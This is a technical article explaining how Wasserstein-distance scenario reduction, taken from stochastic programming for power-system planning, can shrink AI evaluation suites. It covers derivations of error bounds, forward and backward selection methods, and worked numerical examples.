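# Scenario reduction with Wasserstein distances for smaller AI evaluation suites

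## Evaluation suites, scenarios and estimated risk

Scenario reduction is a technique from stochastic programming, the branch of mathematical optimisation that deals with decisions made before their outcomes are known. It replaces a large set of possible futures, each with a probability, with a small subset that has new probabilities, chosen so that average costs change as little as possible. The difference between the two sets is usually measured by a Wasserstein distance, which is the least total movement of probability needed to turn one into the other. AI developers have a similar problem. They test each new model on thousands of prompts, which is expensive, and a few hundred well-chosen prompts might give nearly the same result. No published AI evaluation appears to apply the full method with a verified error bound, though several research groups choose prompts using related techniques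 such as clustering.

An evaluation suite is a fixed collection of prompts or tasks, with a rule for grading the responses and a weight for each item. A prompt can be a one-line question or a job that takes an AI agent (a model that works in steps and uses tools such as a browser or a command line) hours to complete. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis maintains a well-known suite, the Intelligence Index. According to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 5.0.1 combines nine evaluations with a total of 5,156 questions and tasks. Models attempt some of these three or five times, so one pass through the suite takes 6,252 attempts. HLE-Diamond has 1,000 open-answer questions and CritPt has 40 physics problems, but each makes up 10% of the index, so a CritPt problem has 25 times the weight of an HLE-Diamond question.

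Research suites can be even larger. In *Coresets Before Score Sets*, Yao, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) gave 61,498 prompts from 35 benchmarks to 18 models and collected more than a million graded responses. Their aim was to study how few of those prompts would have been enough.

### What makes a suite expensive

For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor and Stroebl (2025) spent about $40,000 on 21,730 agent attempts across nine models and nine benchmarks. The average was under $2 an attempt, but costs vary widely. One full run of GAIA, a benchmark of tasks for general assistants, cost from $7.80 to $2,829 depending on the model and the software around it, according to the cost survey *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026). On the June 2026 version of its index, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured an average cost per task of $0.04 for DeepSeek V4 Pro and $3.25 for Claude Fable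 5.

Repeated runs multiply these costs. A model can answer the same prompt well once and badly the next time, so careful evaluators run it several times. Terminal-Bench 2.0, one of the benchmarks in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026), has agents attempt each of its 89 tasks five times. Running everything in the Holistic Agent Leaderboard eight times would raise its cost from $40,000 to roughly $320,000, according to the cost survey. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), a test of models that operate a computer, runs each model only once, following the practice of the older OSWorld benchmark. The paper attributes that practice to run costs of up to thousands of dollars per model and to an expectation that results vary little between runs when there are more than 300 tasks.

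Then a person or a program has to grade the responses. Checking a multiple-choice answer costs almost nothing. For open-ended work, the grader is often another language model. *Every Eval Ever* (2026), a project to collect evaluation results in a common format, assumes that such a grader adds 60% to the tokens (the units of text that providers bill for). The added cost can be much higher. In *Benchmarking AI Performance on End-to-End Data Science Projects* (2026), seven models produced five projects each for about $13 in total. Grading all of them three times cost $58.87 with one grader model and $36.05 with another.

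Developers pay for the full evaluation again with every new version of a model. They evaluate throughout training, and a released model may come in several settings that each need their own run. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1* page lists five, with index scores from 38 to 50. The cost survey's extreme case is Pythia, a family of research models with 2,464 saved training checkpoints, for which evaluating every checkpoint could cost more than the training did. Time and access are also limited. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), some outside safety testers describe having days instead of weeks with a model before its release, often through a single rate-limited connection that they share with other testers. A smaller suite would help them regardless of computing costs.

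### Risk as a weighted average

Write x₁, …, xₙ for the prompts of the full suite and p₁, …, pₙ for their weights, which are positive and add up to 1. The loss ℓ(M, xᵢ) is a number from 0 to 1 for how bad model M's response to prompt xᵢ is, averaged over the model's own randomness. If a model fails a coding task in one run out of five over the long term, its loss on that task is 0.2. The risk of the model on the suite P is the weighted average of these losses:

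R(M, P) = p₁ ℓ(M, x₁) + p₂ ℓ(M, x₂) + … + pₙ ℓ(M, xₙ)

Suppose a suite has four prompts with weights 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and a model's losses on them are 0.1, 0.5, 0 and 1. The model's risk is 0.04 + 0.15 + 0 + 0.1 = 0.29. A reduced suite Q keeps m of the n prompts and gives them new weights, and the risk R(M, Q) is calculated with the same formula. If the evaluator keeps only the first two prompts, with weights 0.6 and 0.4, the risk is 0.06 + 0.20 = 0.26, which is 0.03 too low.

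The risk is an estimate because evaluators do not observe ℓ(M, xᵢ) directly. They grade one attempt, or average the grades of a few. The estimate is less reliable when the model's results vary more between attempts. The cost survey reports that performance on τ-bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents, can fall from 60% on a single run to 25% when the agent must succeed on all eight runs. The two figures would be the same if the agent either always passed or always failed each task.

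"Model" must also be read broadly, with M standing for the whole configuration, because the loss depends on the instructions around the prompt, the sampling settings, the agent software and the token budget. Epoch AI ran a 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet 16 times on GPQA Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions, and got a mean score of 0.55 ± 0.03, compared with a published score of 0.65. Epoch AI attributes the gap to evaluation settings. If so, the scores are for different configurations, and both may be accurate.

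Some scores do not have this form. AA-Briefcase, the largest evaluation in the Intelligence Index's knowledge-work category, rates models partly by comparing their outputs in pairs, so a model's result depends on other models' outputs as well as its own. Standard scenario reduction needs a loss for each prompt that does not depend on other models' outputs.

It also needs a measure of how similar prompts are, since a kept prompt has to represent the ones that the evaluator drops. The common tool is an embedding, a vector that a language model computes from a prompt's text, so that texts with similar content get vectors pointing in similar directions. Yao and colleagues used a small open model to embed each prompt together with its answer key or test code, and measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two vectors. These steps don't require running the model under test.

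### Power plants and uncertain demand

The operator of an electricity system has to plan which generating units will run over the coming week. A thermal unit, once on, must stay on for a minimum time, and the forecast of demand is reliable for about a day. If too few units are running on Thursday the operator cannot meet demand, and if too many are running it burns fuel for nothing. Stochastic programming handles this by listing scenarios ω₁, …, ωₙ, each a possible course of demand over the week with a probability pᵢ, and looking for the decision d with the lowest average cost:

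minimise over d: p₁ f(d, ω₁) + p₂ f(d, ω₂) + … + pₙ f(d, ωₙ)

Here f(d, ω) is what the week costs if the operator decides on d and demand follows ω.

*Scenario Reduction Techniques in Stochastic Programming*, a review by Römisch, describes the conflict between using enough scenarios to approximate the uncertainty well and using few enough to keep the running time reasonable. The earlier *Scenario reduction in stochastic programming* (Dupačová, Gröwe-Kuska and Römisch, 2003) takes its test case from a real power system with 25 thermal units and 7 pumped-storage hydro units. Even with a single scenario, which treats demand as certain, the problem has 4,200 on/off variables (25 thermal units times 168 hours) and 13,441 constraints. Allowing demand to be low, medium or high on each of the six days after the first gives 3⁶ = 729 scenarios.

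Before 2003, practitioners cut scenarios by ad hoc rules, by sampling, or by deleting them in a way that preserved the mean and variance. Dupačová and colleagues turned the cutting into an optimisation problem, which is to choose the subset of a given size, and the weights on its scenarios, that come closest to the original set. They measured closeness with a distance for which a small value guarantees a nearly unchanged optimal cost. The Wasserstein distance is the simplest member of the family they considered. Their paper is the origin of scenario reduction in this sense, and its main result was that removing half of the 729 scenarios reduced relative accuracy by only about 10%.

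### From schedules to models

The formulas for expected cost and risk differ only in their letters.

| Stochastic programming | AI evaluation |
|---|---|
| Scenario ωᵢ, e.g. one week of hourly demand | Prompt or task xᵢ |
| Probability of the scenario | Weight of the prompt in the suite |
| Decision d, e.g. a schedule for the units | Model M, with its settings |
| Cost f(d, ωᵢ) | Loss ℓ(M, xᵢ) |
| Expected cost of a decision | Risk of a model |
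| Reduced scenario set | Reduced suite |

Reduced scenario sets and reduced evaluation suites also have similar requirements. A planner does not know in advance which schedule will be best, so the smaller scenario set must give about the right average cost for every schedule under consideration. Dupačová and colleagues bound the change in the optimal cost by the largest error over all the relevant decisions. Similarly, a reduced evaluation suite is only worth having if it also works for models that do not exist yet.

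The two cases differ in what people know about the cost function. A planner writes f down from fuel prices, capacity limits and operating rules. It can be slow to compute because, as Römisch notes, finding the cost of one scenario may require solving another optimisation problem. Mathematicians can still prove on paper how fast the cost changes as demand changes. They can also prove where it jumps, which can happen at certain demand levels if the planner still has on/off choices to make after demand becomes known. The theory then needs a different distance.

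No such formula exists for the loss of a language model. The evaluator learns ℓ(M, x) by running M on x and grading the output, one prompt at a time. Roughly, the Wasserstein bound limits the error in average loss to the distance between the two suites multiplied by the fastest rate at which loss can change between similar prompts. The evaluator can compute the distance from embeddings before running the model. The rate depends on the model, however, and may be different for a new model than for its predecessors. Checking it on every prompt would use up the money that the reduction was meant to save.

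### Three sources of error

A score on a reduced suite can differ from a model's true risk in real use for three reasons:

- Reduction error is the gap between the model's risk on the reduced suite and its risk on the full suite.
- Sampling error is the gap between its risk on the full suite and its risk in the use that the suite stands for.
- Measurement error is the gap between the score that an evaluator records on a suite and the model's actual risk on it, because outputs are random and graders make mistakes.

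The total error is the signed sum of the three errors, so they can cancel or add up. The basic Wasserstein bound covers only the reduction error.

Grading mistakes are common enough to change published scores. Epoch AI found an older model, Yi-34B-Chat, scoring 15% on GPQA Diamond, where random guessing would get 25%, because the grader gives no credit for an answer in the wrong format. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) corrected answer keys in one of its benchmarks and changed the grading of another so that slow but correct code would no longer count as a failure. More runs do not reduce these errors, because the grader repeats them each time.

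The random part of the error shrinks with more runs, so cutting prompts can increase it. For pass/fail tasks with equal weights and independent attempts, the standard error from the model's own randomness is at most 1/(2√N), where N is the total number of attempts. One attempt at each of 1,000 prompts keeps it below 0.016, while one attempt at each of 100 prompts lets it reach 0.05. In the worst case, where the model passes each task half the time, the evaluator would need ten attempts at each of the 100 kept prompts to match the full suite's standard error, which is as many attempts as the full suite used. Tasks that a model always passes or always fails add no such noise, so the increase is usually smaller, but a reduced suite with a tiny reduction error can still give a noisier score than the full one.

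Whether scenario reduction is useful to evaluators depends on when the bound holds, given that the loss is a black box and the next model may behave unlike the last. It also depends on whether the bound is small enough to inform decisions. A guarantee that the reduced suite's risk is within 0.4 of the full suite's, on a scale from 0 to 1, could be valid but too loose for a developer to choose between two models.

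## How a Wasserstein distance bounds the error in average loss

Reducing a suite moves weight from dropped prompts to kept ones. In the earlier four-prompt example, the evaluator gets the new weights by moving the third prompt's 0.2 to the first prompt and the fourth prompt's 0.1 to the second. Each move adds to a total, and it adds more the less alike the two prompts are. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest total possible for getting from one suite to the other.

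### The transport problem

As before, the full suite P has prompts x₁, …, xₙ with weights p₁, …, pₙ. Write y₁, …, yₘ for the prompts of the reduced suite Q and q₁, …, qₘ for their weights. The ground cost c(x, y) is the chosen distance between two prompts, and it is zero between a prompt and itself. A transport plan is a table of numbers ηᵢⱼ, where ηᵢⱼ is the amount of weight that moves from xᵢ to yⱼ. The type-1 Wasserstein distance is the solution of a linear program:

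W(P, Q) = minimum over η of Σᵢ Σⱼ ηᵢⱼ c(xᵢ, yⱼ)

subject to

- ηᵢⱼ ≥ 0 for all i and j (no plan moves a negative amount)
- Σⱼ ηᵢⱼ = pᵢ for each i (all of an original prompt's weight goes somewhere, if only to itself)
- Σᵢ ηᵢⱼ = qⱼ for each j (each kept prompt ends up with exactly its new weight)

The program has n × m unknowns, so comparing the 61,498 prompts that Yao and colleagues collected with a subset of 200 would involve about 12 million.

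Suppose the four prompts have these ground costs, invented for illustration:

| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| x₂ | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| x₃ | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.0 |
| x₄ | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0 |

For the plan described above, the sum of weight times distance is 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.10. No plan has a smaller sum, because this one already moves each dropped prompt's weight to the nearest kept prompt. So W(P, Q) = 0.10.

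### Deriving the bound

The distance limits the error in risk only if similar prompts have similar losses. The Lipschitz constant L makes this precise. It is the smallest number for which

|ℓ(M, x) − ℓ(M, y)| ≤ L c(x, y)

for every pair of prompts. The model in the example had losses of 0.1, 0.5, 0 and 1. Its L is 1, since no pair of prompts differs in loss by more than its ground cost and some pairs differ by exactly that much (x₁ and x₄, for instance, by 0.9).

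The bound then takes four steps:

1. Take any transport plan η. Its rows add up to the old weights and its columns to the new ones, so both risks can be written as sums over the plan: R(M, P) = Σᵢ Σⱼ ηᵢⱼ ℓ(M, xᵢ) and R(M, Q) = Σᵢ Σⱼ ηᵢⱼ ℓ(M, yⱼ). The reduction error is therefore Σᵢ Σⱼ ηᵢⱼ [ℓ(M, xᵢ) − ℓ(M, yⱼ)].
2. The size of a sum is at most the sum of the sizes, so the error is at most Σᵢ Σⱼ ηᵢⱼ |ℓ(M, xᵢ) − ℓ(M, yⱼ)|.
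3. By the definition of L, this is at most L Σᵢ Σⱼ ηᵢⱼ c(xᵢ, yⱼ), which is L times the cost of the plan.
4. Steps 1 to 3 work for every plan, including the cheapest, whose cost is W(P, Q).

So

|R(M, P) − R(M, Q)| ≤ L · W(P, Q).

In the example the bound is 1 × 0.10 = 0.10, and the actual error was 0.29 − 0.26 = 0.03.

Step 1 assumes that a prompt has the same loss in both suites, so the bound no longer applies if an evaluator changes the token budget or the grader when switching to the reduced suite. Only step 3 uses the Lipschitz assumption, and it does so only for pairs of prompts between which the plan moves weight. *Knowledgeable Language Models as Black-Box Optimizers for Personalized Medicine* (2025) uses the same kind of bound on a predictor's test error, and notes that the constants need only hold on a finite set containing the data points. Some L therefore always exists for a finite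 suite of distinct prompts, though it may be so large that the bound exceeds 1 and rules out no possible error.

The derivation never uses the triangle inequality, the rule that a detour cannot be shorter than the direct route. Peyrouset and Tran (2026) use the fact that this rule isn't needed to prove a similar bound in *Stability of Two-Stage Stochastic Programs Under Problem-Dependent Costs*. Their bound covers ground costs that are not distances, such as the money a planner loses by preparing for the wrong scenario. One minus the cosine similarity, a possible ground cost for prompts, also breaks the rule. For three vectors at angles of 0°, 45° and 90°, the direct cost from first to last is 1, while each 45° step has a cost of 0.29. The bound still holds with this cost. But the cost falls with the square of the angle when the angle is small, so near-duplicate prompts with slightly different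 losses can raise L. The angle itself, or the straight-line distance between the vectors, is less prone to this problem.

### One distance for every loss

The distance also has a second definition. Imagine that a haulage firm offers to move the weight, charging uᵢ per unit collected at xᵢ and vⱼ per unit delivered at yⱼ, where a negative charge is a rebate. The evaluator accepts only if uᵢ + vⱼ never exceeds the ground cost c(xᵢ, yⱼ). By the duality theorem of linear programming, the firm's highest possible revenue equals the lowest possible cost of moving the weight. If c is a true distance, the best charges come from a single function f, with uᵢ = f(xᵢ) and vⱼ = −f(yⱼ). This gives the Kantorovich–Rubinstein formula:

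W(P, Q) = maximum over f of Σᵢ pᵢ f(xᵢ) − Σⱼ qⱼ f(yⱼ), where |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ c(x, y) for all x and y.

The Wasserstein distance is the most that the average of any function with Lipschitz constant 1 can differ between the two suites. Dividing a loss by its Lipschitz constant L gives such a function, so the bound also follows from this formula.

The formula also shows that the bound cannot be tightened without further assumptions. In the example, let f be each prompt's distance to the nearest kept prompt, which gives the values 0, 0, 0.2 and 0.6. A model with these losses has a risk of 0 on the reduced suite and 0.10 on the full one, so the error is exactly L times the Wasserstein distance. The model's loss grows with distance from the kept prompts, as might happen if its developer had tuned it on the reduced suite.

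A single calculation of W covers every model whose constant is at most L, including models not yet trained, and every grading rule with the same property. By contrast, an evaluator who draws the reduced suite at random and calculates a 95% confidence interval for each of 100 models should expect about five intervals to miss the true average loss. The Wasserstein bound involves no probability of failure, so testing more models does not weaken it, provided each model's constant is at most L.

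### The stability theorem

In stochastic programming the planner mainly wants to know whether the reduced problem has nearly the same optimal cost. Write v(P) for the lowest expected cost that any decision achieves under the full scenario set P, and v(Q) for the same thing under the reduced set Q. The theorem of Dupačová and colleagues says that

|v(P) − v(Q)| ≤ the largest difference, over the relevant decisions d, between the expected cost of d under P and under Q.

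Römisch (2014), in *Scenario Reduction*, gives a simpler version in which the set of allowed decisions is closed and bounded. The proof starts with the decision that is best under Q. Its expected loss under P is at least v(P) and exceeds v(Q) by no more than the largest difference between any allowed decision's expected losses under P and Q, so v(P) can exceed v(Q) by no more than that difference. Swapping P and Q gives the other direction.

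The 2003 theorem allows an unbounded set of decisions, so it needs more assumptions: the cost is convex in the decision, the set of optimal decisions under P is bounded, and Q is close to P. These assumptions keep the decisions that are optimal under Q within a fixed radius, and the "relevant" decisions are the ones inside that radius. Evaluators choose from a finite list of candidate models, and the short proof works for any such list without assuming convexity.

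The optimal decision can change a lot even if the optimal cost barely changes, because very different schedules can cost almost the same. Römisch and Wets (2007), in *Stability of ε-Approximate Solutions to Convex Stochastic Programs*, therefore study the set of decisions whose cost is within ε of the optimum. They prove that this set moves by at most a constant times the largest difference divided by ε. Model rankings have the same weakness. If two models are nearly tied, a tiny reduction error can change which one comes first, though the wrong choice is then only slightly worse.

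Calculating the largest difference exactly would require every decision's loss on every scenario, which is the work the reduction is supposed to avoid. The usual solution is to use an upper bound that is easier to calculate. If every relevant loss function has a Lipschitz constant of at most L, the largest difference is at most L · W(P, Q). *Scenario Reduction Revisited* (2017) cites this stability theory as the reason the Wasserstein distance is a natural choice for reducing scenarios.

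The argument fails when a planner makes decisions in several stages and learns something at each one. Suppose today's price is one cent higher whenever tomorrow's price is going to double. A trader who notices the pattern can make a large profit. Removing the one-cent difference changes the distribution of prices by only a tiny Wasserstein distance, but it eliminates the profit. According to *Entropic Regularization of the Nested Distance* (2021), two distributions can be arbitrarily close in Wasserstein distance and still have an arbitrarily large gap in optimal value. Pflug (2014), in *Multistage Stochastic Programs*, restores the bound with a "nested" distance that also compares what the planner knows at each stage. Evaluators who average a fixed model's losses don't need the nested distance, even for tasks with many steps, because the loss on each task is already a single number.

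### How planners find L

A planner can often work out L from known costs. In an inventory example from Peyrouset and Tran, a shop orders stock before it knows the demand, then pays a holding cost for each unsold unit and a penalty for each unit it is short. If the holding cost is $1 and the penalty is $4, one more unit of demand either saves $1 or adds $4. Whatever the shop ordered, its cost changes by at most $4 per unit of demand, so L is 4.

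The same reasoning works for the electricity operator once it has decided which units to run. Meeting demand as cheaply as possible is then a linear program whose optimal cost is a piecewise linear function of demand. The slopes are the program's dual prices, the costs of supplying one more unit of energy in each hour. Peyrouset and Tran show that the costs of two demand scenarios differ by at most the sum, over all hours, of the difference in demand times the highest possible price in that hour. These prices depend on fuel costs and penalties that the operator already knows. Calculating the highest prices exactly can still be hard, and a cautious estimate makes the bound looser.

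Peyrouset and Tran add a constant γ to cover the jumps that later on/off choices cause. This constant is the most that ruling out fractional choices can add to the cost. The same approach would work for models. If the losses on two different prompts differ by at most L c(x, y) + γ, the same derivation gives an error of at most L · W(P, Q) plus γ times the share of weight that moves. With equal weights, keeping 200 of 61,498 prompts moves 99.7% of the weight, so almost all of γ remains in the bound no matter which 200 the evaluator chooses.

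### Losses that grow steeper

Some costs have no single Lipschitz constant because they grow faster the further a scenario is from the centre. This can happen when prices and quantities are both uncertain, because the cost is their product. For example, the function f(x) = x²/2 rises by 1.5 between x = 1 and x = 2, but by 100.5 between x = 100 and x = 101. No fixed L works for all x, but the change between x and y is at most the distance between them multiplied by the larger of |x| and |y|.

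Fortet–Mourier metrics build this growth into the ground cost. For order r the cost is

cᵣ(x, y) = max{1, ‖x‖ʳ⁻¹, ‖y‖ʳ⁻¹} · ‖x − y‖,

where ‖x‖ is the distance of x from a chosen centre. The metric is the largest difference in average over all functions f with |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ cᵣ(x, y). Order 1 gives the type-1 Wasserstein distance, and order 2 covers the function x²/2. Heitsch and Römisch (2007), in *A note on scenario reduction for two-stage stochastic programs*, recommend order 1 if only the costs or only the requirements (demand, for example) are random, and order 2 if both are. Higher orders apply when the coefficients that link one period's decisions to the next are random as well. Peyrouset and Tran drop the growth factor in one of their corollaries and use the plain Wasserstein distance. That is safe when all scenarios lie within a bounded region, provided that L is made large enough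 to absorb the factor.

For orders above 1, cᵣ is not a true distance, because stopping at a point along the way can give a smaller total than going directly. With order 2, going from 0 to 100 directly gives 10,000, while stopping at 50 gives 2,500 + 5,000 = 7,500. The 2003 method used the direct value, which overstates the metric. Heitsch and Römisch replaced it with the smallest total over routes through the other scenarios and tested the change on the 729 electricity scenarios. When they kept a single scenario at order 2, the old figure was 61% higher than the new one. When they kept 600, the two agreed to three decimal places.

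Order 1 is usually enough for prompts. Losses stay between 0 and 1, so they cannot keep growing steeper indefinitely. Many embedding models also scale their vectors to length 1, so every ‖x‖ is 1 (measured from the origin) and the cost cᵣ is the same for every order r. A higher order could be useful for measuring something unbounded, such as the dollars an agent spends on a task.

### Ranking and choosing models

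Suppose that model A has a lower risk than model B on the reduced suite, by a gap of g. If their constants are L_A and L_B, then A's risk on the full suite may be higher than its reduced risk by up to L_A · W, and B's may be lower by up to L_B · W. The full-suite gap is therefore at least g − (L_A + L_B) · W, and the ranking is safe if

g > (L_A + L_B) · W(P, Q).

With W = 0.05 and both constants equal to 1, the gap has to be more than 0.10. Risks of 0.22 and 0.30 on the reduced suite would not establish which model is better on the full one. The rule applies to the models' actual risks, so an evaluator with noisy scores needs an extra margin for measurement error.

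A less demanding test is sometimes available because the gap is the average of a single function, ℓ(B, x) − ℓ(A, x), which has its own Lipschitz constant. This constant can't exceed L_A + L_B, and it may be much smaller if the two models have high losses on the same prompts. In the extreme case where B's loss is 0.08 higher than A's on every prompt, the constant is 0 and any reduced suite gives the exact gap.

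Developers often need only to pick the best of several models. Let Â be the model with the lowest risk on the reduced suite and A* the one with the lowest risk on the full suite, and suppose every candidate's constant is at most L. Then

R(Â, P) ≤ R(Â, Q) + L·W ≤ R(A*, Q) + L·W ≤ R(A*, P) + 2L·W.

The first and last steps use the Wasserstein bound, and the middle one uses the fact that Â won on the reduced suite. The full-suite risk of Â is therefore at most 2L·W above that of the best model. Pflug defines the approximation error of a stochastic program in the same way, as the excess objective value, in the original problem, of a solution to the approximate one. The stability theorem has a single L·W because it compares only the two optimal values, v(P) and v(Q). The excess risk of Â can be twice as large because the reduced suite may underestimate the winner's risk and overestimate the best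 model's risk at the same time.

The four-prompt suite shows that this can nearly happen. Both models below have constants of 0.5:

| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ | Risk on reduced suite | Risk on full suite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.59 | 0.29 | 0.34 |
| Model B | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.25 |

A developer who relies on the reduced suite picks A, whose full-suite risk is 0.09 higher than necessary. The limit on this excess is 2 × 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.10.

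### Why the bound can be loose or empty

Real errors often partly cancel, but step 2 of the derivation does not account for this. In the first example, moving the third prompt's weight made the reduced risk 0.02 too high and moving the fourth's made it 0.05 too low, which left an error of 0.03. Without cancellation, the error would have been 0.07. The bound is higher still, at 0.10, because step 3 assumes that the loss changes at the maximum rate in every move.

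Yao and colleagues measured how errors cancel on real models. With 80 prompts, their best selection method had an average relative error of 5.0% in the overall score, but 14.1% within the five capability categories, such as coding and mathematics. The overall error was smaller because overestimates in some categories offset underestimates in others. The Wasserstein bound does not assume any cancellation, so it overstates the error for typical models but still holds for an unusual model whose errors all have the same sign.

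Most functions with a given Lipschitz constant look nothing like the losses of a real system. Römisch (2010), in *Scenario Generation*, calls the set of all such functions too large for approximating distributions in many dimensions and recommends narrower classes of smoother functions. Narrower classes give better bounds, but the user has to justify stronger assumptions about the loss.

The bound gives no error figure if L is unknown. The distance is in units of ground cost, which are arbitrary because doubling every ground cost doubles W and halves L. A distance of 0.03 with one embedding is therefore not necessarily better than 0.08 with another. Evaluators can still use the bound to calculate the largest L that would keep the error acceptable. If W is 0.05 and the largest acceptable error is 0.02, then L must be at most 0.4, so two prompts at a ground cost of 0.5 may differ in loss by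 no more than 0.2. Experiments are needed to determine whether language models behave that smoothly.

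## Choosing which prompts to keep and how to weight them

The evaluator can control the Wasserstein distance, which depends only on which prompts are kept and how they are weighted, but not L, which depends on the model under test. The best weights are easy to find once the kept prompts are chosen, but finding the best set of prompts is so hard that evaluators with large suites have to settle for an approximate answer.

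### The redistribution rule

Suppose that the evaluator has already chosen a set K of prompts to keep. Dupačová and colleagues proved that the best weights come from a simple rule, in which each dropped prompt gives all its weight to the nearest kept prompt. The resulting distance, which no other weights on K can beat, is

D(K) = Σ pᵢ · (ground cost from xᵢ to the nearest prompt in K), summed over the dropped prompts.

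The proof uses the two definitions of the distance. In the dual definition, suppose the haulage firm delivers for free and charges for collection at xᵢ the ground cost from xᵢ to the nearest kept prompt, which is zero if xᵢ is itself kept. These charges are allowed because they never exceed the ground cost from xᵢ to any kept prompt. Because delivery is free, the firm's revenue is D(K) whatever the new weights are, so the transport cost is always at least D(K). Moving each dropped prompt's weight to its nearest kept prompt has a transport cost of exactly D(K), so the rule achieves this lower limit.

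The proof does not use the triangle inequality, so the rule also works for one minus the cosine similarity. If a dropped prompt is equally close to two kept ones, the evaluator can split its weight between them in any way without changing the distance. The rule also saves a lot of computation, because the evaluator only finds the nearest kept prompt for each dropped one instead of solving a linear program.

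How much dropping a prompt adds to the Wasserstein distance depends partly on the prompt's original weight. In the Intelligence Index, a CritPt problem has 25 times the weight of an HLE-Diamond question, so dropping the CritPt problem adds 25 times as much to the distance if both are equally far from a kept prompt.

Evaluators often use a plain average instead. Yao and colleagues average the kept prompts within each benchmark, then average over the benchmarks that still have at least one prompt. These scores can be accurate, but D(K) does not bound their error. To get a bound, an evaluator has to solve the transport problem for the weights used in the average, and the distance will be at least D(K).

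### Five prompts on a line

For example, suppose five prompts lie at positions 0, 1, 2, 8 and 10 on a line, each with a weight of 0.2. The ground cost is the distance between positions. A model's losses on them are 0, 0.05, 0.10, 0.40 and 0.50, so L is 0.05 and the true risk is 0.21.

The evaluator can run only two prompts and keeps those at 1 and 8. She moves the weight of the prompts at 0 and 2 to the prompt at 1, and the weight of the prompt at 10 to the prompt at 8. The new weights are 0.6 and 0.4, and the distance is 0.2 × (1 + 1 + 2) = 0.8. The estimated risk is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.40 = 0.19, which is 0.02 too low. The error bound is 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04.

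| Kept prompts | Weights | Distance | Bound on error | Estimated risk | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 8 | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| 1 and 10 | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.23 | 0.02 |
| 2 and 8 | 0.6, 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| 2 and 10 | 0.6, 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.05 | 0.26 | 0.05 |
| 1 and 8 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1.3 | 0.065 | 0.225 | 0.015 |

No pair has a distance below 0.8. A smaller distance gives a tighter guarantee, but not always a smaller error for a particular model. Prompts 2 and 8 happen to estimate this model's risk more accurately than the best pair does, because their errors cancel. With prompts 2 and 10, every error has the same sign, and the total error equals the bound. Weighting prompts 1 and 8 equally also gives a slightly smaller error for this model than the redistribution rule does, but the guarantee is more than 60% looser.

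### Adding or deleting one prompt at a time

With five prompts, it is easy to check all ten pairs. But there are about 10²² ways to choose 10 scenarios out of 729, so Dupačová and colleagues proposed two shortcuts.

Forward selection starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the prompt that makes D(K) smallest, until the set has m prompts. The evaluator then applies the redistribution rule. In the example, the distances for keeping a single prompt are 4.2, 3.6, 3.4, 4.6 and 5.8, so the procedure starts with prompt 2, at 3.4. Adding either 8 or 10 then reduces the distance to 1.0. Prompt 2 is the best single choice because it is in the middle, but it is not in any best pair. Because forward selection never removes a prompt, its final distance is 25% above the smallest possible for two prompts.

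Backward reduction starts with the full suite and repeatedly deletes the prompt whose removal increases the distance least. In the example, prompts 0, 1 and 2 tie for the first deletion. If the evaluator deletes 0 or 2 first, the procedure ends at the best possible distance of 0.8, but deleting 1 first leads to 1.0.

Backward reduction has two versions. In the 2003 version, each deletion starts from the reduced set left by the previous one, with its redistributed weights. The version in Römisch's review recalculates the distance from the original set every time, so if a deleted prompt's weight goes to a prompt that is later deleted too, the calculation includes the full distance that weight has to move.

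The 2003 paper also has a quick way to check how good a subset is, using each prompt's weight multiplied by the distance to its nearest neighbour in the full suite. If an evaluator drops three prompts, the distance between the subset and the full suite cannot be less than the sum of the three smallest products, which is 0.6 in the example. Forward selection's result of 1.0 is therefore at most 0.4 above the best, which the evaluator can tell without finding the best pair. A subset is optimal if the dropped prompts have the smallest products and each one's nearest neighbour is kept. Dropping only prompts 0 and 2 meets both conditions, because no prompt has a product below their 0.2 and both are closest to prompt 1. The check is less useful when an evaluator drops nearly everything, since most prompts then lose their nearest neighbour too.

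### The electricity test

Dupačová and colleagues tried these procedures on the 729 weekly demand scenarios for the power system, all with equal probability. They used the straight-line distance between two scenarios' lists of 168 hourly values as the ground distance. They then divided each reduced set's distance from the full set by the distance for the best single scenario, so 100% means the reduced set represents the full set only as well as that one scenario does.

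| Scenarios kept | Backward, in sets | Backward, one at a time | Forward | Time, backward | Time, forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 3.4% | 3.4% | 3.4% | 8 s | 8,149 s |
| 400 | 8.9% | 8.9% | 8.6% | 8 s | 6,146 s |
| 300 | 13.2% | 13.3% | 11.9% | 8 s | 4,280 s |
| 100 | 25.5% | 25.6% | 24.5% | 8 s | 721 s |
| 50 | 32.6% | 33.6% | 31.8% | 8 s | 212 s |
| 10 | 50.1% | 51.6% | 48.1% | 8 s | 19 s |
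| 2 | 76.2% | 84.2% | 81.9% | 8 s | 9 s |
| 1 | 100% | 102.6% | 100% | 8 s | 8 s |

The paper counts a relative distance of 10% as 90% accuracy, and its result for removing half of the scenarios uses this definition. Ten scenarios, less than 2% of the original number, keep about half of the accuracy. These percentages describe distances, and the test did not measure how much more the operator would pay for a schedule based on 10 scenarios.

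Forward selection was slightly better for most sizes, but both procedures have weaknesses when few scenarios are kept. With two scenarios, forward selection did worse than backward reduction in sets. The same problem occurs with the five prompts, where a good single choice is not part of a good pair. Deleting scenarios one at a time gave 102.6% for a single scenario because the procedure had already deleted the best one.

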